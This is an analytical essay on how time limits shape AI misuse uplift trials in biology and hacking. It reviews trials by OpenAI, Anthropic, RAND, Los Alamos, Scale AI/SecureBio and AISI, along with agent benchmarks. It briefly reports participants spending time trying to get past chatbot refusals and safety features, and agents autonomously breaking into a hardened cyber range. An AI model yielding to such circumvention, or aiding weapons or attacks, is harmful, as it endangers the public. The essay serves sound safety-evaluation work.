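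The same problem makes it risky to extend a success curve past the end of a trial. Research on AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, offers a close parallel. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failing is the same for every minute of work the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord changed his mind after other analyses suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on.

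Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that these curves can't settle the question because they pool many different tasks. If some tasks are risky throughout and others are safe throughout, the pooled curve looks just like one from tasks that get safer as they go. The same mathematics applies to people. If successes in a control arm stop after 100 hours, the remaining participants may be permanently stuck, or they may be making slow but steady progress. Forecasts for 1,000 hours could differ enormously depending on which explanation is assumed. Zhao proposes running an agent on the same task several times to see how often the results agree, but this is harder to do with people because someone who has finished a task once is no longer a beginner at it.

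### Hours lost learning the tool

Participants in the AI arm have to learn to use the AI system, while those in the control arm don't. If they spend their first eight hours learning and make no progress on the task, their success curve starts eight hours late.

If the AI arm loses eight hours, a 10-hour trial of the one-step task would find success rates of 0.8% with AI and 2.0% without, a ratio of 0.4. An AI system that doubles people's speed would appear to cut their chance of success by more than half. The two arms would have equal success rates at 16 hours. In general, if AI makes people s times as fast, the rates become equal after the number of lost hours multiplied by s/(s − 1), so a system that makes people only 20% faster would need 48 hours. By 160 hours, the loss has little effect in any of the three cases. The ratios are 1.66, 2.70 and 3.13, compared with 1.73, 2.86 and 3.20 without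 the loss.

Beginners seem to take a while to get the most out of AI. METR reports that 40% of participants in Hong and colleagues' trial never uploaded an image. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the AI system work out what went wrong, though METR adds that it isn't clear how much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where people had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, AI systems working alone often did better than novices using them. The authors conclude that the novices weren't getting as much help from the systems as they could have.

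More practice with AI doesn't always improve results, or at least not quickly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The slowdown changed little after leaving out up to the first eight tasks each programmer did with AI, or with up to 50 hours of experience using the main tool. If all the lost time came from learning the basics, the slowdown should have shrunk. The programmers were experts working on their own projects, so the result may not carry over to beginners, but it's a reason not to assume that a slow start explains every disappointing trial.

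One solution that Paskov and colleagues collected from practitioners is to bring participants to a similar level of AI skill. Doing this before the clock starts would remove much of the delay caused by learning the tool. It would also make a short trial more like a long campaign, since anyone prepared to work for 1,000 hours can easily spend eight of them learning a tool. The trial would then measure uplift for trained users, and researchers would have to make that clear in the report.

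### AI agents and human experts over time

In the cases so far, the AI arm is ahead at every time limit, apart from a slow start. In other comparisons, the leader depends on the limit. The best-known example is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that METR published in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

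Those agents are now two years old. RE-Bench also compared AI working alone with people working alone, so it isn't an uplift trial. It shows that AI and human performance can have differently shaped curves, but it didn't test the two working together.

Newer agents seem to follow a similar pattern over a longer period. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) compared agents with past contestants in programming contests that last 10 to 14 days and reward gradual improvement. In the one contest where the researchers compared both on the same time scale, the agents improved quickly and then leveled off within runs rated for up to 72 hours. The top ten human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. Results had the same general shape in three other contests, where the researchers matched the agents' computing budgets to human time.

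The comparison probably overstates the humans' late progress, because Liu and colleagues studied the contestants who finished at the top, and improving late is one way to get there. A typical contestant's progress may well have leveled off too. The measured time also includes the hours when the humans slept, so it is a poor guide to how many person-hours they needed to catch up.

It is hard to say when agents stop benefiting from extra time. *ResearchGym* (2026), which gave agents real AI research problems, found that gains typically levelled off after about nine hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then never changed course, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. But in *OWE-Bench*, by Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), all six models scored higher with more time on 26 engineering tasks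 with full limits of 4 to 18 hours. On much shorter tasks the gain can be large. When *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training tasks for other AI systems, raised one agent's limit from 45 minutes to three hours, the agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) appears to contradict this. It looked at 105 research papers by nine agents and found that, on the same problem, longer runs tended to have worse results. However, it compared agents that happened to take longer with agents that finished sooner, without setting different time limits, and its authors attribute the pattern largely to differences between the agents. Similarly, if the slowest people in an uplift trial have the worst results, this doesn't mean that a shorter limit would have helped them.

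The ranking of AI systems also depends on the time limit. In Cole and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full limit. The two were level at a quarter of the full limit, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 10 points ahead at the full limit. A developer who used a short test to decide which of several systems most needed a long uplift trial could choose the wrong one.

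The lead in a contest can change more than once within a day. In a security contest described in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), an AI agent had 2,900 points after two hours, when the leading human team had 7,300. The agent was the first to reach 10,000 points, after about five and a half hours, and did so more than 100 minutes before the team that eventually won. A two-hour limit, a six-hour limit and the contest's actual length would each have led to a different conclusion about how AI compares with human hackers.

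Results from Cole and colleagues also suggest that the early part of a long trial can differ from a short trial. They told Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with the eight-hour limit, even though 38 of its 48 runs under that limit finished within four hours and no run reached its limit. The model had read its deadline early and paced its work to fit. GLM-5.3, from another developer, worked for the same length of time and got the same score whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

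People pace themselves according to the time they have. Someone with eight weeks might spend the first day reading, while someone with one day would have to start the task at once. The share of people who succeed in the first 10 hours of a 160-hour trial may therefore be lower than the share who would succeed in a trial with a 10-hour limit. An AI system that knows the deadline could widen this gap, or could pace its work in a way that favours one arm at some time limits but not others. A published success curve is good evidence about its own trial, but using it to estimate the results of a shorter trial assumes that the deadline didn't affect how anyone worked.

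### Which case a task resembles

The most useful thing to know is whether nearly everyone without AI would succeed given enough time. If so, the success ratio must end up near 1, and a short trial will tend to overstate the ratio a patient attacker would get. If most of them would never succeed, the ratio can keep rising, and a short trial may miss most of the uplift. The first case is more likely when a task calls for a lot of routine work, and the second when people get stuck because they can't tell what went wrong, at least if the AI system can tell them.

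A designer can learn something about this before involving AI at all, by running a pilot with only a control arm and checking it twice. For 100 people, the three invented cases would give these numbers of successes:

| Invented case | By 80 hours | By 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 15 | 27 |
| Three steps in sequence | 5 | 22 |
| Only some people can ever succeed | 10 | 10 |

When the count nearly doubles, as for the one-step task, people are still finishing at a nearly steady rate. When it more than quadruples, most people are partway through a sequence of steps, and the limit falls where the curve is steepest. When it stops growing, more hours won't help the control arm much, although very slow people can produce nearly the same pattern. A real pilot would have fewer people and noisier counts, so it would also help to ask those who hadn't finished where they were stuck.

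The number of sequential steps in the task and the number of those steps that the AI system helps with matter most when the time limit is short compared with the time the whole task takes. Researchers can often find the second number by testing the steps one at a time. If failing a step can send people back to the start, the control arm catches up more slowly, so the uplift lasts longer. The time needed to learn the AI system matters if it is more than a small fraction of the limit.

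A control-only pilot can't show whether AI would raise the number of people who ever succeed, but offering the AI system to participants who have been stuck for weeks would give an early indication. If many of them then finish, the task probably resembles the case where a short trial would have found almost nothing. This part of the pilot would have no comparison group, so it could justify a longer trial but couldn't replace one.

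## Trials lasting hours or days

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports one of the first large misuse trials, in which 100 people had up to five hours each to answer questions about biological weapons. Meta published a hacking trial later that year, and in 2025 Anthropic had small groups plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Two more short trials appeared in 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues tested hacking skills for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, provides the most information about time because the researchers recorded people's answers as they worked.

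A dash marks an empty entry.

| Trial | Date | Participants | Hours allowed | Hours used | Pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology questions | Published January 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | 5 | Median about 3 | – | Slightly higher scores with AI, not statistically significant |
| Meta, hacking | Published 2024 | 62 of its own staff | – | – | – | No significant uplift |
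| Anthropic, acquisition plans | 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Up to 2 days | – | Contractors; amount – | Much higher scores with AI |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, biology tasks | Published 2026 | 57 novices | 1.5 to 13, depending on the task | – | $28 or $50 an hour | Accuracy about 5% without AI, just over 17% with it |
| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | September 2025 to January 2026 | 157 people of differing skill | 8 | – | – | No significant uplift on whole attacks |

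### The first trials

OpenAI's participants answered five questions, one for each of five stages of creating a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Specialists graded the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale without knowing which arm each came from. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though it notes that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

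OpenAI's trial had a five-hour limit because security rules required a supervisor to watch every session. OpenAI concedes that real attackers face no such limit, but only two of the 100 participants ran out of time. The median completion time was 3.03 hours for experts and 3.16 hours for students, and GPT-4 did not make participants noticeably faster.

Participants counted as finished once they handed in an answer, however good it was. Very few scored 9 or 10 on any stage except the first, so most stopped well short of a full solution with nearly two hours left. A ten-hour session would probably have produced much the same scores from the same people. It is less clear how someone who badly wanted the right answer would have used the extra time.

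The limit may have mattered more for students in the AI arm. They had the ordinary version of GPT-4, which refuses dangerous questions, and OpenAI saw them spend a lot of time trying to get around the refusals. The experts had a special version that answered everything, so their larger gain may be due as much to the version as to their expertise. Refusals also took up time in the hacking trial. Aguirre and colleagues report that half the people with AI met at least one refusal, and that 40% of those needed three or more follow-up questions. Like time spent learning the tool, an hour lost to refusals matters far more in a five-hour session than in a long campaign.

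Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models describes a trial with 62 volunteers, half of whom had experience of attacking computer systems. Each volunteer attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3. Meta found no significant uplift for either half. Because everyone used Llama 3 second, the design can't separate its effect from those of practice, which may have raised the second result, and tiredness, which may have lowered it.

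Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested chatbots that are several generations old.

### Two days to write a plan

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic ran its acquisition trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of necessary steps.

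Participants with access to the Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group, and their plans had "substantially fewer critical failures", according to an Anthropic passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. The *System card* for Claude Opus 4, published with the model, includes these trials among the evaluations that left Anthropic unable to rule out a dangerous level of uplift. Anthropic therefore released the model with stricter safeguards.

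With so few people in each group, only a large difference could be distinguished from the effects of chance in group assignment, but this difference was apparently large. It is harder to say how long it would last. A critical failure is a mistake in a plan that would stop the whole effort, and graders find it after the session ends. An attacker following the same plan would run into the mistake and could try to correct it. Some of the control group's failures might have delayed a real attacker by only a few weeks, while others might have ended the attempt, but grading plans after two days of work doesn't show which are which.

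Anthropic has since run trials on harder material. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial aimed at ASL-4, a higher level of danger in the company's safety policy, and its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial". According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's safety case for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several of its models as a significant help to people with basic technical training. Its remaining concern is whether the models could replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. The reviewers want Anthropic to expand its evaluations with human participants, but a two-day trial with novices would give the company little evidence about research that takes experts months.

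### Eight hours of hacking

In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of challenges. About half had AI chatbots from 2025. The two harder attacks showed a floor effect, with nearly all participants failing whether or not they had AI. On the easiest attack, success rates with and without AI differed by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with a technical background. The uplift estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant.

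AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. The paper calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, some motivation to continue, or both. If that is right, an eight-hour limit may be long enough to show most of the help but too short to show its results. Participants who get past the first question with AI's help must still finish the rest of the chain before a trial that counts only completed attacks records any benefit.

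The time limit also affects comparisons of speed. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, although neither figure was statistically significant. Both figures leave out everyone still working at the end. Suppose that unaided people need eight hours on average, that their times follow the one-step curve from the previous section, and that AI makes everybody 2.2 times as fast. Those who finish within eight hours would average 3.3 hours without AI and 2.6 hours with it, so AI would appear to make people only about 1.3 times as fast. This happens because the limit removes the slowest people from both arms, but more of them from the control arm. The speed-up in the trial could therefore be an underestimate, if it isn't just chance.

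For the harder attacks, the AI system seems to have mattered more than the number of hours people had. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that carries out computer tasks by itself, running models from early 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

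Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but researchers ran the tool, and the study had no novices or control arm. A novice might not recognize that a program had hung, for example. Still, the result is a reason for caution about floor effects in older trials. In 2025, almost nobody succeeded in eight hours, even with a chatbot, but that finding was out of date within months.

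Harder targets still take AI agents a long time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on an AISI test in which OpenAI's models, working alone, tried to take over a well-protected practice network. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours respectively. With an eight-hour limit, at least half of each model's successful runs would have failed. The network had no human defenders, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A version of that trial with human participants would need to allow days, even though the AI system might do most of the work.

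Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes a three-day contest. About 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents completed at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the 958 teams without. The AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was 3.2 to 1 overall, but only 1.69 to 1 among the top 5% of teams. Teams chose which category to enter, so differences in skill or enthusiasm may have contributed to the AI teams' advantage.

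The contest's timings have the same problem as those of Aguirre and colleagues. Among teams that solved challenges, those with AI were slightly slower on average, yet the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human teams. This is possibly because AI helped some slow teams reach solutions they would otherwise have missed, which lowered the average speed. Three days were also not enough for every challenge, since three were not completed by any AI team.

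Two smaller studies show how people use AI in hacking contests but can't estimate uplift. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people who worked with AI and received $10 each for taking part. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice, who had an AI tool, with 29 contestants from the year before.

### A best guess every half hour

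The study by Scale AI and SecureBio had 57 participants in two groups. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered short biology questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. They were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task in either the AI arm or the control arm.

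The plan called for nearly 400 answers to the short questions, or about 39 from each of the ten people. That is a reasonable number, but any peculiarity in how one person used AI would affect dozens of answers. The long tasks had more people, but only about 15 on each task.

These are four of the results, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Time limit | Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
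| Virology troubleshooting questions | 1.5 hours each | Ten non-technical novices | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Questions on handling human pathogens | 1.5 hours each | Ten non-technical novices | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 5 hours | Technical novices | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long virology design task | 13 hours | Technical novices | 0.582 | 0.534 |

The trials in the table differ in participants, tasks and scoring as well as time limit, so the table doesn't establish that uplift disappears after five hours. The coding task had 15 participants, and if each either passed or failed, the scores would fit seven passes out of nine with AI and one out of six without. If two or three people had performed differently, the result would have changed considerably. On another five-hour coding task, nobody in either arm scored any points.

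The 13-hour task was also closer to a series of short tasks than to one long trial. Participants spent the first two hours reading a published paper, then did six parts in order, with one hour for the first part and two for each of the others, so nobody could spend more than two hours on any one part. The longest time allowed for a single question was six hours, on a set of research questions given to the short-task group.

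The arms scored about the same on this task, with the control arm slightly ahead throughout. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped mainly with finding the key paper, which they gave to everyone. They also accidentally left a required instruction out of the last part. The longest task in the study therefore provides little evidence about what AI adds over a long session, and its result may mostly reflect the researchers having done the searching for both arms.

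Every 30 minutes, participants had to record their best guess and their confidence in it from 1 to 100, which lets researchers compare the arms at each half hour without running a separate trial for each time limit. For three of the short-question sets, the researchers also counted how many changes would turn each guess into the correct answer. The AI arm's guesses were closer at every checkpoint, so part of its advantage was already there after half an hour.

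After that, the gap tended to widen, as the AI arm's scores rose on most sets of tasks while the control arm's stayed roughly level. In its summary of the study, Scale AI says the advantage "generally persisted over time and often grew". The long virology task was again the exception, and the AI arm's scores on it fell slightly over the session.

This looks most like the case in the previous section where AI raises the number of people who can ever succeed. Searching the internet helped the control arm little in the first half hour and little more after that, while participants with AI kept improving their answers. A trial that stopped everyone after 30 minutes would have found uplift on most of these tasks but underestimated it.

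The paper charts time used and scores separately for each set of tasks, and its discussion doesn't identify a time at which gains stopped. There probably wasn't a single time that applied to every set. The record for the short questions is coarse because their 90-minute limit allows at most three readings.

The stopping rule makes the later readings harder to interpret. Participants stopped when time ran out or when they judged that they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, so those still working after an hour were the ones who thought they were making progress. If an average at 90 minutes includes only people who are still working, it may rise even though nobody's answer has improved. Carrying each leaver's last guess forward avoids this, but it assumes that they would never have improved it. Asking people every half hour whether they are making progress may also lead some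 to stop sooner than they otherwise would.

The study's main result is an odds ratio of 4.16 (a success ratio of around 3.4), with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If the control arm's accuracy was exactly 5%, this interval corresponds to an AI-arm accuracy between 12% and 27%, or a success ratio between 2.4 and 5.3, and even the low end is a large effect for these questions.

The comparison with experts, however, mixes the effect of AI with the effect of time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. On the virology, pathogen and laboratory-technique questions, the novices had up to 90 minutes, three to six times as long. Some experts would surely have done better with another hour, but the study can't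 show whether they would have outscored the novices.

Novices using AI often scored lower than the AI systems did alone. On questions about laboratory techniques, the novices scored 0.253 and the best AI system scored 0.492. They would have scored higher by copying that system's answers, though they had no way of knowing which system was best. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. But on a set of very hard general questions, the novices scored 0.278 and the best system scored 0.211, so their own work sometimes helped.

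This complicates the usual idea that longer sessions reveal more uplift. The AI systems answered these questions from a single prompt, without an hour and a half of back and forth. Where the novices fell short of the AI alone, they lacked a good sense of when to trust it. More time might have taught them that, or might have given them more chances to abandon a correct answer.

### Does it matter if people stop early?

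One argument for short trials is that if participants stop improving before the time limit, a longer trial would cost more without changing the results. Most of OpenAI's participants finished with time to spare, and the control arm in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial hardly improved after its first guesses.

This defence has some merit, because doubling the session will mostly add cost if neither arm is making progress. But in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the AI arm was still improving on most sets of tasks, so the defence would at best apply only to the other arm.

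People are also poor judges of when they have finished. When participants in that study said they were 100% confident, their average accuracy was about 0.45 with AI and 0.35 without. Many presumably stopped because they were sure of a wrong answer. They submitted it and moved on to the next question, but an attacker who acted on it would eventually discover the mistake and start again.

A flat line over 90 minutes doesn't show what would happen over months, either. One control participant had to watch an entire video course to understand software the task depended on. That is a poor use of a five-hour session but an obvious step at the start of a long project, where the knowledge would still be useful for the next problem. People answering a series of unrelated questions have little reason to spend time on this kind of learning.

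The direct test is to give people different time limits for the same task, which none of the trials in the first table did. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) used this design outside misuse research. It divided 393 people into eight groups of 39 to 52. Each group had about 20 or 40 minutes for the whole study and could use AI throughout, only early, only late or never. Even with groups this small, comparing 20 minutes with 40 costs a few thousand dollars, and comparing one day with one month would cost far more.

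The defence of short trials is still fairly good for questions that people can answer at a desk, provided the researchers can show that performance has levelled off in both arms. It fails for work that depends on trial and error. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* names the skill to carry out complex procedures as one of the main barriers for novices, and people acquire much of that skill by making mistakes. A written protocol can stop improving after three hours because the writer has nothing new to react to until the first experiment fails.

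Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an experiment takes a week and a novice has a 10% chance of getting it to work each time. AI doesn't help with the first attempt, but it explains failures well enough to raise the chance of success on each later attempt to 20%. After one week, both arms have a 10% success rate, so there is no uplift. After eight weeks, 57% of the control arm and 81% of the AI arm have succeeded. A desk study that measured the quality of the first plan would have found no uplift, and its participants' answers might have stopped improving well before the time limit.

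AI may also explain failures badly. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts at each laboratory task and still found no significant gain in completion. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed that trial's transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the AI systems frequently gave incorrect advice. Wrong advice loses someone a few marks on a written test, but in a laboratory it can waste a week, and the person may follow more of it the next week. Repeated attempts, which short trials leave out, could therefore reduce uplift as well as increase it.

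Hacking falls somewhere between the two, because a failed attempt on a computer usually takes minutes instead of days. Eight hours allow dozens of failures and corrections on a simple target. The AI agents in AISI's test formed ideas about how the network behaved, tested them and built their own tools, which is much closer to laboratory research than to answering a question. The slower model typically needed nearly two days to break in.

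## Trials lasting weeks

In a trial lasting several weeks, participants have time to fail, find out why and try again. Most of the short trials didn't allow this, though one at Los Alamos that took only days gave participants a second attempt. Two studies have run for several weeks, a 2023 planning exercise and Hong and colleagues' 2025 laboratory trial.

### Seven weeks to write a plan

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on an exercise that the research organization RAND ran with AI systems from the summer of 2023. Forty-five researchers, in cells of three, played violent groups such as a doomsday cult. Each cell had seven calendar weeks to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Each member could spend at most 80 hours on it, or 11 to 12 hours a week, which limited a cell to 240 person-hours. That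 is about a fiftieth of the low estimate for the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, which also had to carry out its plans.

The main comparison used 12 of the 15 cells. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two also had one of two chatbots, which RAND doesn't name. Eight specialists scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The plans averaged 3.52 without a chatbot and 3.30 with one, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

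With so few cells, only a difference of about one point or more would have been statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues estimate that detecting the observed gap of 0.22 points would take ten times as many cells. Under the usual rule that the sample must grow with the square of the precision, the figure would be closer to 20 times. The exercise could rule out a large benefit from these chatbots but not a small one.

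Mouton and colleagues give the limit on each cell's time but not the hours worked, so a weak plan could have come from 240 hours of work or from 60. Effort seems to have varied. The researchers mention that members' differing deadlines and commitments affected the results, and one internet-only cell used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario, which real attackers have no reason to do.

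The 80-hour limit may also have reduced the chatbots' measured benefit. One cell reported that the longer it worked with its chatbot, the more fact-checking it had to do. Another thought the chatbot might even have slowed it down. Fact-checking left less time for planning, much as refusals did in the shorter trials.

A cell outside the main comparison scored highest. According to Walsh's (2024) review of the exercise in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, RAND added this cell partway through because other cells were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. Its members were very experienced with chatbots but lacked expertise in biology or operations. They scored 5.24, compared with 3.57 for the internet-only cell in the same scenario.

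Mouton and colleagues attribute the biological part of that plan mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature, not to the chatbot. This is only tentative evidence that effort mattered more than AI, because just four specialists scored the plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the cell in second place.

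Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more time, skill, resources or motivation might benefit even though their cells did not. Yet they suggest asking participants for fewer hours in future exercises, to make larger studies affordable. Larger studies would help detect small differences in the quality of plans, but the shorter hours would make the exercise even less like a long campaign.

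The result is also out of date. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that newer models do raise the risk. They rely on case studies and did not repeat the exercise, so the two publications differ in both the models they assess and the kind of evidence they use.

### A second attempt at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot, run by Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which people carried out laboratory work instead of only planning it. The laboratory had been studying how GPT-4o could help people with experiments since July 2024, according to Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*. The pilot used a later model, ChatGPT o1, after early volunteers had found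 a version with voice and video distracting.

Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. The work took about three days, and everyone was allowed two attempts. Five people had only the internet, and the other five also had the AI system. On the first attempt, one person without AI and three with it finished. After the second attempt, the totals were three and four. (The text reports only one additional success without AI on the second attempt, but the results table shows two.) A later test found the protein in samples from two of the three people who finished without AI and three of the four who finished with it.

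After a second attempt, the AI arm's success rate was 1.33 times the control arm's, down from 3 times, as would be expected if the control arm were catching up. But with five people in each arm, one person changes an arm's success rate by 20 percentage points. An expert also advised people who were stuck, including before their second attempt. More of the control arm had failed, so more of them needed this advice, which alone could have narrowed the gap.

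The researchers concluded that the task was too easy for the control arm and suggested making future tasks harder by adding constraints such as a shorter time limit. A shorter limit would make uplift easier to detect, but on any task that AI merely speeds up, it would also produce a high success ratio that would not apply to a patient attacker.

The UK AI Security Institute has also done laboratory work of this kind. Hong and colleagues cite its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) among several hands-on studies that were short, had at most ten participants, or both.

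### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues' trial was much larger, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to an arm. The researchers then gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which procedure to follow, how to operate the equipment and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, but only during the sessions.

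Attendance stayed high through eight weeks of difficult and often unsuccessful work. Participants came to 37 of the 39 sessions on average, and 128 of the 153 met the attendance rule of at least 35 sessions. Each arm had 64 of those 128, so the AI system doesn't seem to have affected who stayed. Participants in both arms also reported similar levels of effort and frustration in surveys. But they were paid by the hour, so their attendance doesn't show how long they would have kept going unpaid.

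The 153 participants spent a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, which is within the range estimated for Aum's biological programme. But each was a beginner who had to learn everything alone in about 148 hours.

The trial had five tasks. Three core tasks stood in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA, another genetic material. The researchers released the tasks at different times, so participants had less than eight weeks for most of them.

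| Task | Days available | Success without AI | Success with AI | Milestone without AI | Milestone with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 53 | 78% | 82% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 53 | 55% | 69% | 65% | 75% |
| Cloning | 44 | 18% | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Virus production | 39 | 12% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| Measuring RNA | 23 | 7% | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 53 | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

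The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the control arm to 7 in favour of the AI arm. A 20-point gain from AI within eight weeks is therefore very unlikely for similar participants using these AI systems.

The researchers had expected a gain of that size. When they decided how many people to recruit, they assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The planning figures for cell culture, 53% and 58%, were close to the actual rates. Those for cloning were 58.5% and 85.5%, compared with actual rates of 18% and 16%, and virus production was also much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilots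 or more time.

AI's clearest benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, on a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would have given a P value about twice as high. Among the 128 people who met the attendance rule, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). That comparison leaves out people who may have stopped coming because the work was going badly, but it probably isn't very misleading, since equal numbers remained in each arm.

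Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks other than the warm-up into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI arm for 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17.) These are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a few more people who start well can put the AI arm ahead at every later step. A statistical model that accounted for this put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

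Most of the milestones came late in a task, so they couldn't distinguish participants who had made a good start from those who had barely begun. In virus production, more participants in the AI arm achieved full success than reached the milestone, which measured something different. The researchers had relaxed the criterion for success after the trial, before they knew which arm each participant was in, but they didn't change the milestone.

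### The success curves

Hong and colleagues published a Kaplan–Meier success curve for each task. These curves include participants who left early only up to the time they left, whereas the percentages in the table count them as failures.

In cell culture, half the AI arm had succeeded by day 31 and half the control arm by day 45, a gap of 14 days. The paper also reports that the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average (33.3 days versus 39.3; 95% confidence interval for the difference, one to 11 days). These averages count anyone who hadn't succeeded by day 53 as having taken 53 days. Many people in both arms never succeeded, so counting them this way narrows the gap between the averages.

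These results closely fit the earlier one-step case. If people in each arm succeed at a steady rate that gives the final totals of 55.3% (control) and 68.8% (AI) on day 53, half the control arm should have succeeded by about day 46 and half the AI arm by about day 32. Both predictions are within a day of the actual results. At the same rates, a 16-week trial would end with about 80% of the control arm and 90% of the AI arm succeeding. The success ratio would fall from 1.25 to 1.13, even though the AI system would still have saved people weeks of work. But the close fit may be partly luck, and it doesn't rule out that some of the people who failed would never have succeeded.

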